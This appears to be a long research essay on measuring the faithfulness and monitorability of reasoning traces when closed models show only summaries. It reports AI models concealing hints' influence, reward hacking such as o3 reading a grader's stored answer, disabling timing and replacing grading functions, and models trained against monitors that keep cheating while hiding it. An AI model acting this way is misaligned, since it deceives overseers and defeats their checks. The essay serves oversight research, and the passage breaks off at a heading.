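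Suppose a model states in its hidden reasoning that it used a hint, and the summariser removes that statement. A researcher who sees that the hint changed the answer, but finds no mention of it in the summary, will wrongly record that the model used the hint without disclosing it. Running the same prompt five more times may not expose the mistake, because the summariser may leave out the statement every time.

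Across the whole study, the error mainly runs in one direction. If the summariser never invents a mention, every summary that mentions the hint comes from a trace that does too. At least 40% of the 1,800 raw traces must then mention the hint, and the model stays silent about it in at most 60%. There is no useful limit the other way. To get the true rate, the researcher would have to know how many mentions survive the summarising:

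> share of raw traces that mention the hint = share of summaries that mention it ÷ share of mentions that survive

| Mentions that survive | Raw traces that mention the hint | Raw traces that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

All four rows fit the same summaries. With more calls, the researcher could make the 40% figure more precise but still couldn't determine which row is right. Counting the 450 missing summaries widens the range further, to 0–68% of all 2,250 traces.

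Even the upper limit holds only if the summariser never adds a mention of the hint that the trace lacks. A summariser given the prompt as well as the trace could take the hint from the prompt. If it kept every real mention and added one to 10% of the traces that had none, the 40% would correspond to a true rate of only 33%. Added mentions are probably rarer than omitted ones in such a compressed text, but a researcher without the raw traces can't measure either.

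Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem, because the summariser may omit more from one than from the other. Suppose both models mention the hint in 60% of their raw traces, but the first writes short traces and the second writes long ones, where a single sentence is more easily lost. If the summariser keeps 80% of the first model's mentions and 50% of the second's, the summaries will show rates of 48% and 30%. The second model will look much less honest, although both mention the hint equally often. The same could happen when comparing easy questions with hard ones, or low effort with high.

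### What summaries do to their readers

Many studies will rely on people to read the summaries, and a summary can raise a reader's trust without improving their judgement. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people each used a chatbot to help solve ten logic problems like those used in American law school admissions. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, a second also saw summaries of its reasoning, and a third saw full traces.

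| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The chatbot got only five of the ten problems right, so readers had many chances to catch errors. The summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point without helping people solve more problems. The comparison is fairly clean because GPT-5 provided the help in both the answer-only and the summary group. But people in the summary group also rated the reasoning after every problem, which may have affected their trust.

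The result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 provides only summaries, so Fernandes and colleagues used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the explanations still came from a different model. Participants also had to press a button to see the final answer. The lower score therefore doesn't show that people would do worse with GPT-5's raw traces than with its summaries.

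In a smaller experiment with 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found that certainty cues in a model's displayed reasoning increased trust. This suggests a summariser that removes hedges could make an answer more persuasive without making it more reliable.

Neither experiment tested trained researchers, who may read more critically. Still, a study that uses people to judge a model's honesty or accuracy from summaries should have some of them judge the same responses without the summaries. If the second group is just as accurate, the summaries didn't improve people's judgments, though they may have made people more confident.

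### What a study of summaries can claim

Summaries are most useful when they mention misconduct. If a coding agent's summary mentions a plan to write the expected test results directly into the program, a researcher can check whether the program contains them. If it does, the summary adds evidence that the agent did this deliberately, which the code alone might not show. One confirmed case establishes that the behaviour occurs. When the provider doesn't charge for writing summaries, as with Anthropic, the only added expense of searching thousands of them for such leads is reading them.

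Summaries are also the right material for some questions about monitoring. A company that runs a closed model as an agent can give its monitor only the summaries, the actions and the output. A researcher who wants to know how well that company could catch a cheating agent therefore needs to measure the combined performance of the reasoning model and the summariser. The result may no longer apply once the provider changes either one.

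Li and colleagues propose that papers make such distinctions explicit in a short "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and the access tier, and marks each link between the evidence and the claim as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is licensed if every link the claim needs is supported. It is conditionally licensed if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, and the authors should then say how the assumption could be tested. If any link is unsupported, the conclusion is not licensed.

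In their own example, a university wants to audit a tutoring assistant that may defer to false expert opinions. The evidence supports using a monitor to flag affected answers in cases like those tested. It doesn't support showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because the link from the model's computation to the trace failed to find support. For the hint study, assuming that people have checked the monitor's labels, the statement might look like this:

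| Claim | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can find mentions of the hint in summaries | Agreement between the monitor and people who read the same summaries | Licensed |
| At least 40% of the 1,800 raw traces mention the hint | Also, that the summariser doesn't invent mentions | Conditionally licensed |
| The model conceals its use of the hint in 60% of these cases | Also, that the summariser keeps every mention | Conditionally licensed |

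The last result is too generous. A summariser that cuts a trace to a fifth of its length is unlikely to keep every mention, yet the claim gets the same label as the much safer one above it. The rules also put researchers who test a link at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues count a link as unsupported even when the test was inconclusive, so a team that tests its assumption without a clear result has no licence for its conclusion, while a team that never tested keeps a conditional licence. Funders who adopt the standard should ask how likely each assumption is to be true, as well as whether researchers have declared it.

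## Studying faithfulness without the raw trace

Researchers test the faithfulness of reasoning traces in two main ways. In a hint test, they add a cue to the question and check whether the trace mentions the cue's influence. In an intervention test, they change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. On a closed model, an outside researcher can add a cue and see whether the answer changes, but can't check the raw trace for a mention of the cue or run an intervention test.

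### The hint test

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor favours B.
3. Keep the responses in which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Read the traces of those responses and count how many acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

> acknowledgement rate = switched responses whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched responses

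The first three steps need only the answers, so they work on any model. The fourth needs the raw trace, because a summary may leave out the one sentence about the professor. An outsider studying a closed model can therefore count the switched responses but not the acknowledgements.

Some answers would have switched without the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and sensitivity to wording changed 1% to 5% of answers, while their hints typically changed 10% to 30%. A trace shouldn't count as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect, so the rate needs a correction:

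> corrected rate = acknowledgement rate ÷ (1 − chance switches ÷ all switches)

The researcher estimates the chance switches by repeating the plain questions and counting how often the answer moves to the option the hint would have named. In the running example of 15,000 hinted samples, 15% of answers switched, and chance accounted for 3 of those 15 percentage points. If 40% of the traces acknowledged the hint, the corrected rate would be 40% ÷ (1 − 3/15) = 50%. This assumes that no trace acknowledges the hint when the answer switched by chance.

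Well-chosen questions make the correction smaller. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and then hints at a wrong answer. The model is unlikely to guess that wrong answer without the hint. A researcher can use the same design on a closed model.

### The intervention test

In an intervention test, the researcher:

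1. generates a trace and an answer;
2. cuts the trace short, edits it or replaces it;
3. makes the model answer from the altered trace; and
4. counts how often the answer differs from the original.

The simplest version, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace mattered. If it stays the same, the model may not have used the trace, or the question may have been easy enough to answer without reasoning.

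Zaman and Srivastava also swap traces between the plain and the hinted question, and measure how likely the model is to give the hinted answer:

> direct effect = P(hinted question, plain trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)
>
> indirect effect = P(plain question, hinted trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)

P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the "hinted trace" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the model is more likely to answer B when given the plain question with that trace, the hint acted partly through the reasoning, even if the trace never mentions the professor. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also distinguishes influence that passes through the trace from influence that goes directly from prompt to answer, but its gradient-based measures require the model's weights.

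Customers of closed models can't do any of this. They receive the raw trace only in encrypted form, if at all, and can't edit it. They can't use an output cap to force an early answer either, because the cap ends the response. The closest substitute is to compare answers at different effort levels, which shows whether the amount of reasoning affects the answer but not whether any particular passage does.

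| Step | Can an outsider do it on a closed model? |
|---|---|
| Ask with and without the hint | Yes |
| Select the answers that switched | Yes |
| Estimate chance switches | Yes, by repeating the plain questions |
| Decide whether the trace acknowledges the hint | No. A summary may contain a mention, but its silence proves nothing |
| Cut, edit or replace the trace | No |
| Make the model answer from an altered trace | No |

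### Anthropic's study of 2025

The best-known hint test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers science. The hints included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, and an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without permission.

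When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The rate of acknowledgement rose only modestly with training that rewarded correct answers, and then levelled off.

Anthropic's customers also had access to the model's traces at the time, so an outside group could have repeated the study on the same model and disputed the 25%. With Claude Opus 5.5, an outside group could repeat only the part about switched answers.

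### Open-weight models in 2026

Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six similar types of hint. The study took 41,832 calls, and the five hints that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

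Young didn't correct for chance, but the sixth hint allows a rough estimate. It only moved the target answer to the top of the list, without adding text, and 3.1% of answers switched to the target. The new order may have caused some of those switches. The last column below uses 3.1% as the chance rate.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% | 50% |
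| A professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% | 59% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 80% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 47% | 77.7% | 83% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 54% | 79.4% | 84% |

The correction matters most for weak hints. It cuts the gap between the first two rows from 18 percentage points to about 10. Without the correction, anyone comparing hints, or models that differ in how easily a hint sways them, could mistake a statistical effect for a difference in honesty.

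DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The rate also varied with the kind of hint in a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It is therefore hard to judge a model by a single acknowledgement rate without a description of the test.

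Outsiders who study closed models might look for acknowledgements in the visible answer instead. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, checked how much they would miss by searching for hint-related keywords in the traces and answers of the same 12 models. The 10,506 responses that followed a hint divided as follows:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
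| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The trace almost always mentioned the hint when the answer did, and it still mentioned the hint in 82% of cases when the answer did not. The lack of any mention of a hint in a closed model's answer is therefore poor evidence that its reasoning didn't mention the hint either.

The gap may be smaller than measured. The keywords for the earlier-answer hint include "consistent", and those for the grader hint include "evaluation", both of which appear in ordinary reasoning. Traces are also much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain accidental matches. Many answers were a single letter, given in response to a prompt that told the model to select exactly one option. Young calls this suppression, but a model that gives only the choice it was asked for hasn't necessarily hidden anything.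 Researchers who want to measure candour in answers should ask the model for an explanation.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared on that list more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave him out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They did this for 50 lists, with 100 samples for each combination of list, model and type of reason.

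| Model | Lists that still included the item (extreme / plausible) | Explanations that disclosed the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, so the models did use these traces. The disclosure rates are harder to interpret, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the model had listed Einstein anyway and had nothing to disclose. If so, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate of 35% could be as high as 63% when counting only the lists that omitted the item. The correction barely changes the results for extreme reasons, which models seldom disclosed. But a sentence about hating humans is unlike what these models normally write, so the low disclosure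 rate may not generalise to their own reasoning.

Hao and colleagues left out closed models because those models' reasoning isn't publicly accessible. When a hint changes a closed model's answer, a customer can still ask the model why it chose the new one. That tests the model's explanations to users, but Hao and colleagues' results give reason not to treat such explanations as a record of the reasoning.

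### When an unmentioned hint isn't proof of unfaithfulness

Researchers who can read every trace still disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention something. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They support the continued use of traces for monitoring, but want researchers to verify a trace before relying on it as an explanation.

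Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from hint tests, which count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, and no readable text could list every influence. On three small models, their hint test labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the trace had influenced the answer without mentioning the hint. Swapping traces between prompts gave similar evidence.

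Their other argument is weaker. They sampled each question many times and found that, for the professor hint, one model's chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 runs reached about 90%. They take this as a sign that the model detects the hint but doesn't always have room to mention it. But a 13% chance of acknowledgement per run is enough to reach about 90% over 16 independent runs. A monitor usually sees only one run, and at that rate it would miss the hint 87% of the time.

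Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it omits an influence, but the omission is still a problem for anyone who relies on the trace to reveal what influenced the model. Telling an incomplete trace from one that is disconnected from the answer requires an intervention, so a researcher who negotiates trace access should ask to submit edited traces as well as to read the originals.

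### The result depends on the classifier

Hint tests produce thousands of traces, so researchers usually have a program or another model decide which ones acknowledge the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three such classifiers to the 10,276 switched responses from *Lie to Me*. A list of text patterns gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised the rate to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is the least certain, because Young's results for the separate hint types imply about 82% for the patterns alone.

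The classifiers' results differed most for the professor hint. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces, and Claude found one in 53.9%. In a typical case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and says that it also arrived at B. The model mentions the hint but doesn't say its answer depended on it, so either classification is reasonable, depending on whether the question is if the model mentioned the hint or if it said it relied on it.

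The choice can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

A classifier can produce a plausible total even when most of the acknowledgements it reports are false. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own hand labels. Only 36% of the traces the judge marked as acknowledging the hint actually did so, and it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements. The false positives nearly offset the misses, so the judge would report a true rate of 10% as about 8.6%. It still agreed with the hand labels on 80% of traces, because most traces contained no acknowledgement and were easy to label correctly.

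With raw traces, researchers can find and correct such errors. They can label a sample by hand, run a second classifier, or re-examine the same text when someone proposes a better definition. Claude's judgements cost Young only $48.99 for the whole set, about half a cent per trace. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range.

With a closed model, outsiders can apply the same precautions only to the summaries. Two classifiers may agree that a summary merely mentions the professor, even if the raw trace included a statement that the model was deferring to him. If a developer publishes an acknowledgement rate for its own closed model, outsiders can't test how much the figure depends on the developer's classifier.

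### Can visible step-by-step reasoning stand in?

A researcher might avoid the hidden trace by turning off the model's built-in reasoning, where the provider allows it, and asking the model to think step by step in its answer. The researcher then receives all the reasoning text, can judge it repeatedly, and pays nothing for hidden tokens. The visible steps also come before the final choice, so the model can use them as working memory, as it would a hidden trace.

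Such a study can show how openly a model reasons when prompted in this way, which is useful, especially to companies that prompt it the same way. It doesn't show how openly the model reasons in its hidden trace, because developers may train the two kinds of text differently.

Chua and Evans found that reasoning models described what influenced their answers much more often than ordinary models did, although both were asked to think step by step. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. If R1's traces had been hidden and a researcher had used V3's visible reasoning as a substitute, they would have greatly underestimated how often R1 described the influence. Telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors didn't help significantly.

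R1 and V3 are different models, so comparing them doesn't measure what happens when a customer turns reasoning off in a single model. But Chua and Evans offer a plausible explanation that could apply there too. Developers often train models to write visible text that pleases a reader, and readers may dislike an answer that admits to following a hint. When they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses with the same answer, it rated the one that didn't acknowledge the hint higher in 63% to 71% of the pairs that weren't tied, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the systems developers use in training, so the evidence is indirect.

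If the hidden reasoning stays on, as it must in many recent models, the visible steps are an even worse substitute, because the model may have settled on its answer before writing them. In one of Young's examples, a hint pointed DeepSeek-R1 to the wrong answer on a question about diabetic patients with catheters. Its trace gave a medical reason for the correct option, but its visible answer supported the hinted option with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. Someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that explanation.

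A researcher can edit visible reasoning and paste it into a new prompt, but this isn't the same as editing a trace. In a case study by Hao and colleagues, a model attributed an instruction to the user when it appeared in the user's prompt, and treated the same instruction as its own decision only when the researchers placed it inside the trace.

### Claims that a closed-model study can make

Without raw traces, a study can't claim that a model hid a hint's influence in its reasoning, that a passage of reasoning caused an answer, or that one closed model reasons more faithfully than another. It can make these narrower claims if it meets the conditions beside them:

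| Claim | What the study needs |
|---|---|
| The hint changed a given share of answers. | Plain and hinted runs of the same questions, with chance switches subtracted |
| The model's answers acknowledged the hint in a given share of switched cases. | A prompt that asks for an explanation, and at least two classifiers checked against human labels |
| The summaries mentioned the hint in a given share of switched cases. | The number of missing summaries, the model version and the date |
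| At least a given share of raw traces mentioned the hint. | The same information, and an explicit assumption that the summariser doesn't invent mentions |
| The model left out the hint when asked to explain its choice. | Questions on which the plain answer hardly ever varies, so that the hint is very likely to have caused the switch |
| The model followed hints more often at one effort level than another. | The same questions at both levels, with reasoning token counts |
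| The model acknowledged the hint in visible step-by-step reasoning. | The exact prompt, and a statement of whether hidden reasoning was on |

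## Studying monitorability and reward hacking without the raw trace

Outside researchers can't see a closed model's raw trace, which limits their work on monitorability as it does their work on faithfulness. Researchers measure monitorability by comparing what a monitor catches with the trace and without it. On a closed model, outsiders can test the monitor only without the trace.

### How to measure monitorability

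The researcher first needs a way to label runs that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as extra tests that a coding agent never saw. The measurement then has three steps:

1. Give a monitor the actions alone, meaning the task, the tool calls and the output.
2. Give the same monitor the same runs with the raw traces added.
3. Set the threshold both times so that the monitor flags the same share of honest runs, and compare the shares of cheating runs it catches.

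Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 coding runs, and the researcher accepts false alarms on 5% of the 800 honest ones. These figures are illustrative:

| What the monitor sees | Cheating runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Detection rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 110 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 55% | 0.52 |
| Actions and trace | 170 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 85% | 0.81 |

The trace raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points, which is the figure a safety researcher usually wants. The comparison would mean little without a fixed false-alarm rate, since a monitor can catch every cheat by flagging every run.

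The last column contains the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simplest form:

> g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. In the example, a monitor that sees only actions scores 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52. A monitor that flags every run, or none, scores zero.

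The score multiplies the share of cheating runs a monitor flags by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that flags 20% of cheating runs and no honest ones scores only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Most companies would prefer the second monitor, so papers should report both rates as well as their product.

Guan and colleagues' suite covers more than cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test in it. In outcome tests, the monitor has to identify a property of the output, such as whether the model exploited a grader. In process tests, it has to identify which steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In intervention tests, which include hint tests, it has to determine whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer.

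Intervention tests need a correction for answers that would have switched anyway. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the full formula, which for a hint test becomes:

> intervention g-mean² = corrected detection rate × √(true negative rate with the hint × true negative rate without it)

The corrected detection rate works like the corrected acknowledgement rate in the previous section, so a monitor that flags 40% of the switched answers in that example would again have a corrected rate of 50%. If the monitor also doesn't flag 95% of the hinted answers that didn't switch and 99% of the plain answers, the score is 0.5 × √(0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.48.

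Researchers disagree about the second half of that formula. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, leave out the true negatives because a hint may influence a response without moving it to the hinted answer. A monitor that flags such a response isn't necessarily wrong. They acknowledge that without a penalty for false alarms, a model could get a perfect score by describing everything in its prompt as influential.

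The result also depends on what other information the monitor has. When Yeadon and colleagues told monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they gave monitors the right answer. A test of monitorability should give the monitor only the information it would have in real use.

### Why an outsider can't compute the gain

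A customer of a closed model can fill in only the first row of the table. In the example, the customer would know that the monitor misses 90 of the 200 cheating runs, but not how many of those 90 it would catch with the trace. The trace could raise the catch rate by as much as 45 percentage points or not at all, and more calls wouldn't narrow that range. It could even lower the rate, since OpenAI found a few cases in which a long trace made the monitor mix up the order of events.

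Google DeepMind's alternative doesn't help either, because researchers need a trace to use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* provides a prompt that any capable model can use to score a trace's legibility and coverage. The paper presents this method as a complement to stress tests against deliberately evasive models, not a replacement for them.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show that the actions-only score, the one available to outsiders, may not track the one that matters. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, lower at most trace lengths when it saw only the trace, and generally lower when it saw everything. A customer who measured the actions-only score would have concluded that Astra was easier to monitor.

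Even the improvement on actions was partly misleading. In one environment, both models included the same confidential figures in their work, but Astra usually put them somewhere more conspicuous. OpenAI notes that Astra scored better there because it was worse at hiding the violation, though no less inclined to try.

### What happened when OpenAI trained traces against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, made the comparison between traces and actions well known when OpenAI published it in March 2025. The researchers had a language model read the traces of frontier reasoning models on coding tasks and look for reward hacking. According to Bürger and colleagues' summary, the monitor caught the hacks with high reliability. It also did substantially better than a monitor that saw only outputs.

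Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, so the model lost reward when its trace looked suspicious. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it in a way the monitor could recognise.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced the same effect in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its trace, then picked a version that often failed the hidden tests and concealed this. That version cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other solutions, so a flag was slight evidence against cheating. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the figures show how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is.

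This makes good news about a closed model hard to interpret. If a developer reports that its monitor now flags 1% of runs instead of 10%, the model may be cheating less, or it may be writing about cheating less. Customers don't know whether the developer used the monitor's verdicts in training. The developer may even have done so by accident. Yan and Hewitt cite a May 2026 OpenAI investigation into the effects of accidentally grading traces.

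Outsiders therefore have reason to want the test repeated on every new model, since each is trained differently. They can do part of this themselves by keeping a private set of tasks with exploitable graders, running each new model on it, and counting the exploits in the code. If exploits stay common while the developer's trace monitor flags far fewer than before, something is wrong with the monitor or the traces. If both numbers fall, there may still be subtler cheating that neither method detects.

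### Reward hacking in the actions

The actions alone can provide strong evidence of reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases from the research organisation's tests of OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to run almost instantly. In another, o3 changed how the software compared two results so that any answer counted as equal to the right one. In a third, it replaced the grading function with one that always reported success.

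Anyone who reads the code can see what happened in these cases, and METR found them without raw traces. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run from the three task families where it had found cheating. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks where many scores are pass or fail, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs and then reviewed the runs Claude flagged. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of the HCAST runs and, eventually, in every run of one RE-Bench task. It suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function.

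METR checked the two methods against each other on runs from an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods' misses were independent, a standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five cases found. But subtle cheating probably escapes both methods, so six is more likely to be too low than too high. METR warns of a possible significant underestimate.

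Other outsiders can repeat this work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* ran o3 ten times on one of the tasks, in which the model has to speed up a training script, and used a second model to judge the transcripts. The judge classed all ten runs as reward hacking. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning, but some of o3's visible messages were revealing, such as "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

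### Whether the model knew it was cheating

The author of that replication suspected that o3 had simply misunderstood the task. Code rarely settles this question, because a confused model and a dishonest one may write the same shortcut. The table separates what an outsider can establish from actions and what depends on the reasoning:

| Question | Best evidence | Does it take the raw trace? |
|---|---|---|
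| Did the model alter the tests or exploit the grader? | The code and tool calls | No |
| Did this raise its score? | A second score from a repaired grader | No |
| Can the model recognise the action as unwanted? | Its answer when someone asks afterwards | No |
| Did it regard the action as cheating when it acted? | The trace, or comments the model left in its code | Usually |
| Did it consider cheating and decide against it? | The trace | Yes |

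METR made considerable progress on the third question. After o3 proposed the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were fine. These answers show that o3 could tell the difference when asked, but not that it had considered the user's intention before acting.

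METR also added various sentences to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. These results make it less likely that o3 cheated because of a simple misunderstanding. But it may still have treated the task as a puzzle in which loopholes are fair, or not believed the story about the scientists.

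Some cases remain ambiguous even to a careful reader. On one programming task, models often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit might have come from cheating in training. Someone with the trace could at least check whether the model thought it was using material the user meant to provide.

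One of METR's findings did depend on access to the traces. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged traces contained such reasoning. The traces were terse, often without complete sentences, but people could still follow them.

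The pilot confirmed that o3's reasoning matched its behaviour in these cases, which output data alone could not have done. It didn't measure how much researchers gain from reading traces. The 15 cases were the most suspicious in the set, and ten random ones are too few to show what the classifier missed. If one in 20 of the remaining runs had involved cheating, a sample of ten would have contained none about 60% of the time. Each trace that METR examined closely resembled the explanation o3 gave in its output, so the traces may have added little in these blatant cases. Traces would be most valuable for a model that cheats more subtly and doesn't explain itself.

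### What weakens monitorability

In 2026, several groups tested what makes traces more or less useful to a monitor. They used open-weight models because they had to read the traces and, in some cases, retrain the models.

Yan and Hewitt found that a flawed reward can make traces uninformative, even if nobody trains the traces themselves. They trained two versions each of gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, one on a correct reward and the other on a flawed one. In the coding task, for example, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests. In another task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it.

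The versions with the flawed reward cheated in 87% of runs on average, and the others in 5%. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after traces that were mostly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the trace shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the information often wasn't in the traces.

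The monitor in this study saw the task and the trace but not the output. With the output, anyone could have caught the long answers by counting words. A company that also checked outputs could therefore catch more than 18% of such cheating, but the trace would contribute little. Yan and Hewitt found that a common flaw in training was enough to make the trace this uninformative, without a deliberate attempt to fool a monitor. Customers of a closed model don't know which rewards its developer used or how many of them were faulty.

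Bürger and colleagues challenge the more hopeful view that a monitor can rely on the trace whenever the model needs it. Others had inferred this from Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model must write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Bürger and colleagues tested the inference on open-weight Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models with up to 31 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They considered only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning.

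They then removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand traces for each version. If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a record field labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either fact as a reason.

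A further test showed that each fact influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't give the fact as a reason. The researchers took traces written without the fact, put the fact back into the prompt, and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. Restoring sex moved the answer only about 7% as much as it did with fresh traces, and restoring the thyroxine field moved it 14% as much.

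Unlike an innocent influence such as a patient's sex, a plan to sabotage a computer system might take many explicit steps that are harder to leave out of a trace. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when the behaviour requires a long enough run of dedicated reasoning. Still, their result means that a hard task doesn't guarantee an informative trace. Testing this took about 5,000 GPU hours, and an outsider couldn't do it on a closed model at any price, because the method involves cutting traces short and forcing an answer.

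### What improves it

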